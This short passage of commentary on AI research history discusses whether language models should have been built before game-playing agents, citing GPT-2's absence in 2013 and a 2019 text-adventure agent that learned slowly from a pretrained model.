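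Karpathy's implied alternative, building language models first and agents afterwards, is just as hard to test. GPT-2 did not exist in 2013, and most of the people training agents on games were not the ones who would have built such a model. Yao's 2019 text-adventure agent is the closest thing to a test of the idea, and it learned slowly even though it started from a pretrained model.
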